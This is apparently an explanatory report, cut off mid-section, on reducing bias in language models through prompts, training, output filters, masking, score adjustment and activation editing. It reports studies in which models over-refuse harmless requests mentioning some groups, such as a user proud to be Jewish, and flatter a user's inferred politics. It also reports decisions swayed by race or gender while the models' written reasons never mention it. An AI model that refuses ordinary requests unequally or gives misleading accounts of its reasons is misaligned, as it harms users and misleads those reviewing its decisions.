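The researchers could not train GPT-4o-mini because OpenAI keeps its weights private. Safe RLHF does not support the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Llama and Qwen3. The SFT entry for Mistral is blank because the paper gives two conflicting figures.

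Prompts did better than training for most models, but no prompt was best for all of them. A warning did almost nothing for Llama-3.1, whereas question rewriting nearly eliminated its stereotyped answers. The reasoning prompt worked best for five models and worst for DeepSeek chat. Among the training methods, only task vectors were often competitive with the prompts, and they damaged the models' other abilities. With task vectors, Llama-3.1 lost 22.6 percentage points on a reading test and 34 on a test of cause and effect. SFT and DPO barely affected these abilities.

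The second test set, FairMT-Bench, contains 10,195 conversations of five turns each. The score is the share of final answers that automated judges rated unbiased. Reasoning scored highest for every model, at 94.4% to 98.6%. The warning raised Llama-3.1 from 76.8% to 89.2% and GPT-4o-mini from 66.3% to 93.6%. Question rewriting lost most of its advantage because long conversations are hard to rephrase without changing their meaning. For Llama-3.1 it reached only 78.8%, lower than any of the training methods. A company choosing a prompt for a chatbot should therefore not rely on results from short questions.

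### Does prompting really beat training?

Xu and colleagues conclude that prompting generally works better than training, but one reason to doubt this is the training data. SFT, DPO and the task vectors all used StereoSet, a collection of stereotypes about race, gender, profession and religion. In one item about a physicist getting ready for work, the stereotyped continuation describes an older white man with glasses, and the anti-stereotyped one describes a young woman with perfect vision. Both describe a particular person, so training on such items teaches a model to replace one guess with another rather than to say that it lacks information, which is the correct answer to every BBQ question in the test.

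With different data, fine-tuning can improve on prompting alone. *Enhancing Fairness in Large Language Models for Clinical Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) fine-tuned three older models using a dataset of 25,020 questions paired with unbiased answers. Anti-bias prompts reduced stereotyped answers, and fine-tuning reduced them further. However, the fine-tuned models also received the prompts, so the result supports combining the two methods, not fine-tuning alone.

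The small size of the models is a weaker objection. When Xu and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, prompting worked better on larger models, while the results of training hardly changed. Raj and colleagues compared their methods with eleven earlier ones on models of up to 70 billion weights. Revision alone and revision combined with training were the two best methods on every model. Training alone produced only modest gains, but it consisted of 90 steps on 600 examples, so this was not a strong test of training either.

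The score is a bigger problem. It counts "unknown" as unbiased, which is right for questions that lack the information needed to answer them. But Xu and colleagues left out the BBQ questions whose text gives the answer, so the test cannot distinguish good judgement from evasion. A model that replied "cannot be determined" to every question would score 100%, although it would be useless for screening applicants.

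Question rewriting raised Llama-3.1's share of "unknown" answers from 24.6% to 93.2%. But when the model did choose a person, it was no less likely to make the stereotyped choice (63% of the time before rewriting and 65% after). A tool that must rank applicants cannot decline to choose, so it may gain little from this prompt.

The Bias-Free Score can also obscure overcorrection, because it counts every anti-stereotyped guess as a success. Before revision, GPT-4o-mini gave 53.1% stereotyped and 27.2% anti-stereotyped answers. After revision, it gave 20.8% and 35.7%, and scored 79.2% even though it now guessed against the stereotype more often than with it.

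Xu and colleagues also recalculated the scores with "unknown" counting half, so that 50% means stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers balance. Llama-3.1 scored 40.1% untreated, 39.9% after DPO, 47.7% with reasoning and 48.9% with question rewriting. Both prompts still scored closer to 50% than DPO did, so their lead does not depend only on the generous treatment of "unknown". But the finding applies to ambiguous questions and these training data. It does not show that prompts would fix a biased hiring or lending tool.

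### Decisions about people

In 2023, adding a few sentences to the prompt seemed almost enough to remove discrimination from a language model's decisions about people. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Claude 2.0, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They asked it 9,450 yes-or-no questions about 70 decisions, such as whether to offer someone a job, approve a loan or grant parole. The versions of each question differed only in the person's age, race and gender.

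*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* measured discrimination in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of a "yes". A group's discrimination score is its log-odds minus those of a 60-year-old white man. A score of +1 would raise a 50% chance of a "yes" to 73%. Without any intervention, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disadvantaged people over 60.

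One of the best prompts told the model that it could see the full profile only because of a technical quirk and that taking any protected characteristic into account was "NOT legal". It then asked the model to imagine a version with those details removed. The average discrimination score fell to about 0.15, enough to change a 50% chance to 54%. The decisions still correlated about 92% with the original ones, so the model was not just giving everyone the same answer.

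However, the description of each person was only a paragraph long, and Tamkin and colleagues warned that résumés or medical records might give different results. Karvonen and Marks later found that anti-bias prompts stopped working in hiring tests with realistic detail, as Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentFairBench*.

Even in short scenarios, a prompt can reduce the differences between groups and still distort the decisions. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, adapted 65 of the scenarios for GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B. They also wrote a blind version of each, without race or gender, to show what the models decide when they do not have that information. Telling the models not to discriminate, or to ignore race and gender, partly reduced the group differences but moved the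 answers further from the blind ones. For GPT-4.1, the average distance rose from 3.85 in log-odds to 4.85 when it was told not to discriminate and to 4.64 when it was told to ignore race and gender. When it was asked what it would have decided without the information, the distance was 9.24.

In a scenario about a scholarship, this last request turned GPT-4.1's preference for men into a larger preference for women. Both models also became more likely to say "yes" overall when told to ignore race and gender. Tamkin and colleagues' correlation could not have shown such a shift, because it stays the same if every answer becomes more favourable by the same amount. They also compared the new decisions with the original, possibly biased ones rather than with blind decisions.

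*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of a prompt depends heavily on its wording and on the model. The study used 8,373 real US mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents, and gave four small models two versions of each. One version kept the original neighbourhood's data, and the other used data from a mostly White neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances were the same in both.

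None of the three anti-bias prompts reduced bias in all four models. Without any of them, Llama-3.1-8B rejected the minority-neighbourhood versions 12.0 percentage points more often. Telling it to consider only the finances and disregard the neighbourhood cut the gap to 5.6 points, but giving it the role of a fair-lending examiner increased the gap to 14.1. For Qwen2.5-7B, a general request to be fair and obey lending law increased the gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points, while the examiner role reduced it slightly, to 3.8.

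The prompts also affected the reasons the models gave for rejecting applicants. The instruction that halved Llama-3.1's gap also made the model cite credit history more often for applicants from minority neighbourhoods, even though the applications contained no credit history. Qwen2.5 often gave the reason "Other", which leaves an applicant with nothing specific to correct or dispute. With the request to be fair, it gave this reason in 68.1% of rejections when an Illinois application came from a mostly Black neighbourhood, and in 41.7% when the same application came from a White one. Without the request, the figures were 61.1% and 46.2%.

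These figures may not apply to a lender's actual system. The models were small, the applications lacked credit scores, and the researchers did not use the chat format each model was trained on. They acknowledge that the wrong format can change how closely a model follows the system prompt, where they had put the anti-bias instructions.

Tests of newer models also give mixed results. *RupeeBias* (2026), a study of economic guidance for people in India, added the sentence "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased" to the system prompt. Many models showed smaller group differences in their salary estimates, but in English, DeepSeek V3.2 hardly changed and GLM 5.1 became more biased. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tried two anti-bias prompts in a simulated hiring task. Neither consistently reduced bias, and both changed how likely the models were to hire anyone.

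Asking for variety may not be enough to reduce bias in generated descriptions of people. In *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026), a prompt asking for 20 diverse user profiles without stereotypes brought no statistically significant improvement on any kind of bias, and the results varied more from run to run.

### Removing the information instead

Deleting a group marker is more reliable than telling the model to ignore it, because a model cannot use a detail it never receives. In the mortgage test, the two versions of each application differed only in the neighbourhood's relative income and its share of minority residents. Without these two fields, the versions would have been identical, and each model would have given both the same answer because random word choice was turned off. Real applications from different neighbourhoods may still differ in other ways that reveal where the applicant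 lives.

Christian and Mazor gave each model a tool for removing race and gender from a question and sending the edited version to a fresh copy of itself. If the editing is complete, race and gender cannot affect the copy's answer. But when told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool in only 24% of cases, and a third of the questions it sent still contained gendered pronouns. When told not to discriminate, it almost never used the tool. A deployer can avoid both problems by having its own software remove the details before the model sees the question.

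Changing the prompt does not work reliably when the text being judged reveals group membership through dialect or writing style. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) instructed two models not to mark students down for grammar, spelling, style or non-standard English. Both still did, with medium to very large effects. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), giving one model the role of an unbiased linguistic analyst reduced the difference between its ratings of two dialects by 67%, from 2.03 to 0.67. The same role increased the difference in Llama 3.2 from 1.19 to 1.47.

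### Extra text and delay

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Xu and colleagues counted the tokens that Llama-3.1 needed for BBQ. The averages per question are below.

| Prompt | Tokens read and written | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 77 | 7 |
| Revision | 101 | 25 |
| Reasoning first | 141 | 61 |
| Question rewriting | 440 | 210 |

The delay depends mostly on how many tokens the model writes, because it produces them one after another. Revision and rewriting also need a second pass, which cannot begin until the first has finished. The UK government rates the delay that prompting adds as "low". That is reasonable for a warning but not for question rewriting, which required 30 times as much writing. The delay would be noticeable in a live chat but would hardly matter in a tool that screens applications overnight.

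### System prompts that introduce bias

Putting information about the user in the system prompt can introduce bias. Neumann and colleagues measured how much the negativity of a model's description of a group varied with the audience. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo". When it identified the user as a nationalist, the model wrote that centrists lacked courage and conviction. When users gave their politics in their own messages instead, the descriptions were neutral and almost the same.

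The experiment does not prove that the text's position in the prompt alone made the difference, because the wording also differed. The system prompt included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message contained only a statement such as "I am a socialist". The first wording is close to an instruction to adopt the user's presumed opinions. The practical lesson for a deployer is similar either way, because system prompts often include instructions to adapt to an audience.

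A line in the system prompt that describes the user can also affect the model's decisions. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked four patients for an organ transplant differently depending on whether the system prompt or the user's message said that the user was Black. When the system prompt said so, the model also imitated African-American speech in its answer.

The way a prompt describes the task can bias the results. *Polarization by Default* (2026) had models select social media posts using differently worded prompts. A general prompt disadvantaged female authors (−0.033 on the study's scale), while prompts asking for popular or controversial posts slightly favoured them (+0.009 and +0.011). The prompt the study calls neutral still produced a left-leaning selection (+0.144).

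Political slant is particularly hard to correct with an instruction. According to *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, a model infers even from a standard test prompt who is asking and what answer that person wants. An instruction to be even-handed may therefore work in the developer's test but fail with a user whose politics the model infers from the conversation. The test should include users who seem to be on the left or on the right, as well as users who give no sign of their politics.

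## What can filtering or correcting the outputs achieve?

An output filter checks the model's answer before anyone uses it, so it can stop a biased answer even when the model has failed to follow an instruction in its prompt. But a filter stops only what it detects, and it usually checks each response separately.

### Score, threshold and action

Most filters are classifiers, models that sort texts into categories. The classifier reads a response and computes a score, such as the probability that the response is hateful. If the score reaches a threshold chosen by the operator, the software blocks the response or has it revised. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies such a threshold to the probability that a text is unsafe. With a threshold of 0.8, a response that scores 0.75 reaches the user. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would stop it, but would also stop more responses that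 are harmless.

Blocking a response is the quickest action, but it leaves the user without an answer. Flagging it for a person to review allows more careful judgement and suits decisions that can wait, such as those on job applications. Having a model rewrite the response to remove bias still gives the user an answer, but it can make a good response worse, as self-revision prompts sometimes do. Some operators let software handle the clear cases and have a person judge those with scores near the threshold.

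A badly chosen threshold can make a good classifier perform badly. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial moderation services with five million queries in 2024. One test set, ToxiGen, contains machine-written hate speech that mostly avoids slurs. Google's Perspective API missed 75.4% of the hateful texts in it and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Yet it would score a randomly chosen hateful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 82.9% of the time. A lower threshold would therefore have caught many more hateful texts, but it would also have wrongly flagged more harmless ones.

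Adjusting a filter's threshold doesn't help if its classifier wasn't built to detect the bias in question. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm as the ready-made text categories, but not stereotypes or political slant. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) found that filter models detect hateful and toxic text accurately but do poorly on stereotypes. For example, a hate-speech filter would not flag the résumés in which ChatGPT made women younger and less experienced than men.

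Other filters work from written rules. *BiasGuard* (2025) presents a model that reasons through a set of fairness rules before it judges a text. It did better than widely used bias classifiers on five datasets. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight models that read the operator's own policy each time they judge a text. An operator could write a policy about stereotypes or one-sided summaries and change it without retraining the model. But when OpenAI gave the larger model several policies at once, it judged only 46.3% of texts correctly under all of them, according to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025). This measure is strict, since one error under any policy counts against the whole text. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

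### How long a filter takes to set up and run

An operator can connect its software to a ready-made filter within hours. A blocklist is about as quick but matches only exact wording. With Microsoft's *Custom categories (rapid)*, which needs no training step, the operator describes the problem and supplies up to 1,000 samples, and the service looks for texts with a similar meaning. Training a new classifier on Microsoft's service takes about five to ten hours, according to the company's *Quickstart*. That excludes the time needed to collect and label examples, and a conventional classifier needs thousands of them. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that updating a filter for a new kind of content took 40 to 90 hours by hand and 16 to 24 hours with an automated system developed for the study.

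A filter delays every response. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) measured delays of about 8 to 32 milliseconds for small classifiers on a data-centre chip. In *RealGuard* (2026), larger classifiers with one, three and eight billion weights took 29, 50 and 68 milliseconds respectively. Users would hardly notice these delays. However, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that a filter that writes out its reasoning took about 10 seconds per verdict and was less accurate on responses than one that took 68 milliseconds. The UK government rates the delay from filtering as "low", but that rating is right only for filters that don't write out their reasoning.

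Chatbots make filtering harder because they display text while the model is still writing. A filter that needs the complete response has to hold it back, or the user will read a biased passage before the filter can stop it. Yu and colleagues simulated responses averaging 160 tokens, with a filter that took 36 milliseconds per check. A single check at the end adds only 36 milliseconds, but at 40 tokens a second the user waits four seconds before seeing anything. Pausing to check each of 16 short passages adds 576 milliseconds. The team instead checked each passage while the model wrote the next, which adds 36 milliseconds in total at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second.

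### A million responses a day

Suppose a chatbot gives a million responses a day, of which 0.5% are biased. Its filter catches 90% of the biased responses and wrongly flags 2% of the unbiased ones.

| | Biased | Not biased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,500 | 19,900 | 24,400 |
| Released | 500 | 975,100 | 975,600 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 4,500 of the 24,400 flagged responses, or about 18%, are biased. The filter wrongly flags a small share of the unbiased responses, but there are 199 unbiased responses for every biased one. It still cuts the share of released responses that are biased from 0.5% to about 0.05%.

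Whether that is worth the wrong flags depends on what happens to flagged responses. If the software blocks them all, 19,900 good answers a day never reach users. If a person reviews each one for a minute, the work takes 407 hours a day, or 51 people on eight-hour shifts. Rewriting them takes 24,400 extra generations a day but does less damage than blocking when a flag is wrong.

A larger share of a filter's flags will be right if the operator uses it only where the bias is common. Suppose half of the biased responses come from 50,000 requests for salary advice. A filter for those requests alone would flag 2,250 biased responses and 950 unbiased ones, so about 70% of its flags would be right. A second, slower filter can recheck the flags from the first. OpenAI does this for content about biology and self-harm, and says its reasoning filter has used as much as 16% of all computing power in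 some recent launches.

Real filters may do worse than the one in the example. Hartmann and colleagues tested five services on four sets of texts. No service caught 90% of the hateful texts while wrongly flagging only 2% of the others on any set. Amazon's did best on a set of online comments, where it missed 8.1% of the hateful ones and wrongly flagged 7.5% of the others. At those rates, fewer than 6% of the flags on the example chatbot's responses would be right. Yu and colleagues ran five newer ready-made filters on BeaverTails, a set of chatbot responses, checking each response sentence by sentence. The filters wrongly flagged between 6% and 24% of the safe responses. Test sets often include harmless texts that resemble harmful ones, though, so filters might raise fewer false alarms in ordinary conversations.

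Bias is also harder to recognise than open hatred. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) used Meta's Llama Guard 3 filter to count how often compressing a model changed whether its responses were biased. A check of 100 questions suggested that the true rate of such changes on some datasets might be only half the filter's figure.

### Why a filter misses an outcome gap

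In 35 of the 1,000 pairs of résumés in the earlier example, only the White-named version passed. The tool's stated reason for rejecting the Black-named version might be that the applicant has too little experience managing a team. That explanation may sound reasonable, and it doesn't mention race or show that the same résumé passed under another name, so a filter that checks only this response has no basis for blocking it.

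Unequal advice is just as hard to catch. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) asked GPT-4 and a LLaMA model for career advice on behalf of users with different identities. Both models advised everyone, but the quality of the advice differed systematically between identities. A filter that looks for refusals or insults would not have detected this difference.

An operator can make the missing comparison by running each application again under another name and having a person review those whose result changes. In the example, the person would review 50 of the 1,000 résumés. This method doubles the cost of running the model and detects only bias that depends on the name.

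### Hiding group signals

Software that removes names, pronouns, honorifics and photographs before the model reads an application has to detect these signals, but it doesn't require data on the applicant's actual group. The operator needs that data to check whether the outcome gap has closed, and should store it separately from the text given to the model.

Hiding the obvious signals often leaves others in place. In the study by Keita and colleagues, much of the salary gap came from descriptive wording that would remain after names and pronouns were removed. A model may also infer race from the name of a college. Dialect is especially hard to remove. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes research in which language models portrayed African Americans positively when the text stated their race, but judged them negatively when only the dialect implied it. Deleting the stated race from such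 a text would leave the dialect, which does more harm. Rewriting the text in standard English would remove the dialect, but could change what the applicant meant.

Masking is also the wrong method when group membership matters to the task, as pregnancy does to advice about medicines.

### Combining several generations

A model can answer the same question in different ways, and an operator can mix these answers to match a chosen standard over many questions. In *MPF*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this approach, which they call Multi-Perspective Fusion, on the tone of answers about universities. They turned an article about an imaginary "X-University" into questions and replaced the name with those of 30 real universities. The tone of the original article was the target for all 30, so a model that matched it would speak equally well of every university.

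The researchers wrote five system prompts, which told the model to be optimistic, realistic, empathetic, cautious or critical. An algorithm then used 100 questions to give each prompt a weight, so that the mixture of tones came as close as possible to the target. For a new question, the software picks one prompt at random according to the weights. If the "cautious" prompt has a weight of 0.7, the model answers cautiously 70% of the time. In a second version, the software draws three answers this way and a model merges them into one.

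The main measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(i) log(P(i)/Q(i)), where P(i) is the share of answers with tone i and Q(i) is that tone's share in the target. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. On 40 new questions, it fell from 2.07 for the ordinary model to 0.09 with one answer and 0.07 with three. The average error on individual questions fell much less, from 0.26 to 0.18 with one answer and 0.20 with three. The overall mix of tones was close to the target, but the error on a single answer could still be large.

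Much of this improvement may be possible without several perspectives. With the settings used for the one-answer version, the algorithm concentrated the weight on the cautious perspective for every university. An operator might get a similar result by telling the model to be cautious.

The method can also reproduce a bias. When Guan and colleagues used simulated answers from a recruiter who favoured top universities as the target, the algorithm selected optimism for those universities and caution or criticism for lower-ranked ones. The tone of the answers closely matched the recruiter's. When the weights differ between groups, the software needs information about which group a question concerns. If the same weights suit every group, it needs this information only during testing.

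The experiment measured tone, so it does not show whether the method could narrow a gap in decisions. The method also uses more compute, since merging three answers takes four generations instead of one.

### Adjusting scores and cut-offs

A screening tool that scores applicants can be corrected more directly. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 men but 450 women reach the cut-off of 70. The outcome gap is 5 percentage points. If another 50 women scored 69, lowering the cut-off to 69 for women alone would close the gap. The employer would need to know each applicant's gender, and it would reject a man who scored 69 while accepting a woman with the same score, which the law may forbid.

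Lowering the cut-off for everyone requires no information about individuals. But it may narrow or widen the gap, depending on how many men also scored 69, so the employer has to measure the result.

A third method corrects the scores themselves. The software scores each application once with a woman's name and once with a man's, then uses the average. If the scores are 68 and 72, the applicant gets 70 either way, so the name can no longer affect the result. The software only has to recognise and replace the name. The method doubles the number of model runs, and any other signals of gender in the text can still affect the score.

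Separate cut-offs can also hide a problem without solving it, by equalising two groups' pass rates while many individual results still depend on a name. In the *PNAS* study, models marked women down in some occupations and men down in others, so a single adjustment in favour of women would have made the bias against men worse. The employer would have to measure and adjust each occupation separately, and some occupations may have too few applicants for a reliable estimate.

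### Human review

Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw, the Google company behind the Perspective API, advises its customers against full automation. But a person who reads one rejection at a time can miss an outcome gap between groups, as a filter can, because each decision may look reasonable. To find the gap, reviewers need each group's pass rate or pairs of similar applications with different results. They need to know applicants' groups for this comparison, but not while judging an individual application.

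In content moderation, knowing more about the author can help. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews a 2019 experiment in which people were significantly less likely to label a tweet offensive after learning its likely dialect. Reviewers also have their own biases. The paper covers a 2022 study in which people with more racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black language and more in African-American English.

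### Filters and refusals that treat groups unequally

Developers train filters on such human labels, so the filters can learn the labellers' biases. According to the same review, classifiers from 2019 were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African-American English. Moving the threshold does not solve this. In *How AI Fails* (2025), a toxicity classifier had a higher false-alarm rate for African-American English at every threshold plotted except the extremes.

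Newer filters have similar faults. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the safety filters of image generators with prompts in five English dialects. One filter blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English 28.3 percentage points more often than those in standard American English. The study also tested standard prompts with a similar number of typing errors, and concluded that unfamiliar spelling alone did not explain the gap. The difference varied by dialect and was close to zero for Indian English in some tests.

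A filter may also flag text merely because it mentions a group. Hartmann and colleagues gave Google's text moderation service 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them hateful, and it flagged 385. Their audit also found that most services often missed hate speech about disabled people, and that the services frequently relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. Before using a filter, an operator can check for this fault by testing it on pairs of harmless sentences that differ only in the group they mention.

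Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested three current filters on sentences from the web. The table shows the percentage of sentences each filter flagged, grouped by whom the sentences mentioned.

| Filter | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
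| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

These differences are large, but the sentences were not counterfactual pairs. A simple blocklist of sexual words also flagged more of the sentences about women and transgender people, so part of the difference may come from sexual content. The overall rates are high partly because the researchers used sentences that at least one older filter had already flagged. Two people who read a sample of 500 sentences would have kept 91.3% of those the three filters flagged. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed in that sample, so the figure does not apply to ordinary text.

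Filters have particular difficulty with context when members of a group reclaim a slur. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) found that moderation models' agreement with people about such uses was close to chance and often below it. When the researchers tried to steer one of the models, ShieldGemma, its results improved only because it lowered its scores for acceptable and unacceptable uses alike, not because it became better at telling them apart.

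Models can also refuse harmful requests more often for some groups than for others. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 800 templates for harmful requests, such as an essay arguing that some group should not hold important jobs. They inserted 41 groups into each and gave the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama-3.1-70B. All three refused more often when the target was Mexicans than when it was Americans, Canadians or French people. Among religions, they refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Only GPT-4o showed no significant difference between genders. Gemini's safety filter, set to block only content with a high probability of harm, made no significant difference to the responses.

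Stronger protection against abuse can come with more refusals of harmless requests. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. The older Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Models often protected disabled people less well. For example, Airavata, an Indian model, gave harmful answers to 9.0% of hostile prompts about people with mental disabilities.

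Across the 21 models, how often a model refused harmless prompts had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how often it complied with harmful ones, so making a model refuse more does not reliably protect anyone. An output filter cannot correct unequal refusals of harmless requests, because the model has not written an answer for the filter to release.

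## Can bias be reduced inside the model without retraining it?

If a model accepts a résumé under one name and rejects it under another, its internal state must differ between the two runs. Activation editing is meant to remove that difference while the model runs, before the difference affects the answer. This could correct a gap in outcomes that a filter cannot detect in any single response. Soft prompts also leave the weights unchanged, but they act on the input.

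### How to find a race or gender direction

At each layer, a model represents every token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Each vector is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and many concepts correspond to a direction in this space. The more a text expresses a concept, the further its tokens' points lie along that direction.

To find a direction for race, a developer runs the model on many descriptions of people, divided into two sets that are alike except that one uses names typical of Black Americans and the other uses names typical of White Americans. The developer averages the model's activations for each set and subtracts one average from the other. This cancels out what the sets have in common, such as jobs and qualifications, and leaves a vector that points from one group towards the other. The same procedure with men's and women's names gives a gender direction.

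The developer then scales the direction to a length of 1. The position of an activation v along the scaled direction u is their dot product, v·u, which is found by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose activations for White-sounding names have an average position of 3 and those for Black-sounding names an average of 1. If later layers use this difference, the name affects the decision.

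Steering adds the same vector to every activation. Moving everything back by 1 would shift the two groups from 3 and 1 to 2 and 0, which are still 2 apart. Steering can therefore shift the model's behaviour as a whole, but it does not remove the information about group. Setting every position to 0 removes the difference, but neither group was at 0 before, and later layers may not work properly with values that rarely occurred in training.

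Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used a less disruptive method, affine concept editing. It moves every activation to the midpoint between the groups:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here b is the midpoint, (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. An input at 2.8 moves to 2.8 − (2.8 − 2) = 2, and an input at 0.9 also moves to 2. The formula is the same for everyone, so using it does not require knowing or guessing an applicant's group. The edit does not change the parts of v at right angles to u, which should preserve most of what the model has computed about the applicant's experience.

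Karvonen and Marks subtracted one correction for race and one for gender at every token in every layer. When calculating the directions, they divided each number by its standard deviation to give less weight to numbers that vary widely for unrelated reasons. This reduced the damage to Google's Gemma-3 models, which could no longer give valid answers when the researchers set the positions along these directions to zero.

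### Hiring tests in which prompts failed

Karvonen and Marks first tested whether anti-bias prompts still work when the task resembles real hiring. They took 111 real résumés of IT workers and changed the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman. A model acting as a screening agent then decided whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions:

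- a short reminder that discrimination by race, gender or pregnancy is illegal
- an emphatic warning, taken from Tamkin and colleagues, against discriminating either for or against disadvantaged groups, with a mention of legal consequences
- a request to check for hidden assumptions, such as unnecessary job requirements that might exclude some groups
- a long statement of fairness principles, which warned that favouring any group risks replacing one bias with another

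These instructions seemed to work when the prompt contained only the résumé and a simple task. The race gap, averaged over the four instructions, was below 2 percentage points in all four open models. The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points.

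Asking the three commercial models to write a sentence or two of reasoning before deciding removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all these tests, the average gaps reached 12 points, and 15 with some individual instructions. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, even though two of the instructions forbade favouring any group.

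The models' preference for Black and female candidates more likely comes from their training than from the praise of diversity on Meta's careers page. When Karvonen and Marks removed the passages about diversity, gaps of similar size remained. They also found the same preferences when they used the details of Palantir, a data analysis company, for a job in Texas. Gao and colleagues used neither an anti-bias prompt nor a description of company culture, and most of the newer models in their study also favoured Black and female candidates. The two preferences tended to occur together, which Gao and colleagues attribute to the training developers use to shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from general text.

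The simple test may also have hidden bias because it was too easy for candidates to pass. The four open models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates in that test, which left few borderline cases where a name could change the result. With the realistic details, they accepted 40% to 83%. A company that interviews one applicant in ten should therefore test its tool at that acceptance rate.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports a similar failure with Japanese résumés. All five models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, favoured women, and an instruction to be gender-neutral did not meaningfully reduce the bias. Hiding the names with a privacy filter led GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests because the filter's output conflicted with the model's safety rules.

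### Reasons that never mention race

Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the bias. In conditions where the decisions showed a clear gap, Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. Neither check found an explanation that mentioned race or gender.

They also tested Claude 4 Sonnet with its built-in reasoning, which was trained by the developer and might be expected to reflect the real decision process more closely. The model chose Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the candidate's apparent group, but again the reasoning never included this as a factor. In one pair, the model accepted Tamika Williams, reasoning that her 20 years of IT experience and engineering degree made her "interview-worthy" despite a background in government and the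 military. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, citing that background and a lack of modern technology experience.

### What editing achieved

After affine editing, the gaps in the four open models were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, even in tests that combined General Motors' details with strict selection, one of the settings where prompts had failed.

Karvonen and Marks calculated the directions from the short invented scenarios of Tamkin and colleagues, not from the résumés. The edit therefore worked on texts that were longer and quite different from those used to prepare it. It also worked on résumés without names, to which the researchers added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured graduates of the historically Black institutions,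 and editing the race direction greatly reduced this preference.

The table shows how the edit affected the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the share of candidates accepted in the realistic hiring test.

| Model | Change in MMLU score (percentage points) | Acceptance before editing | Acceptance after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.1 | 39.7% | 32.9% |
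| Gemma-2 27B | −0.5 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.1 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −3.7 | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the correction of bias, but this cannot fully explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B. Even if its race gap had been 12 points, raising White candidates to the level of Black candidates would have increased the average by only 6 points, and the gender gaps were generally smaller. The edit apparently also made the model more lenient towards everyone. An employer would then have to adjust the selection rule and measure the gap again.

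In the simple test, where there was little bias to correct, acceptance changed by at most 1.8 points. Overall, the evidence is strong for these four models, but it covers only two racial groups, two genders and IT jobs, and the prompts did not include detailed job descriptions.

### Why an edit can fail on a reformatted prompt

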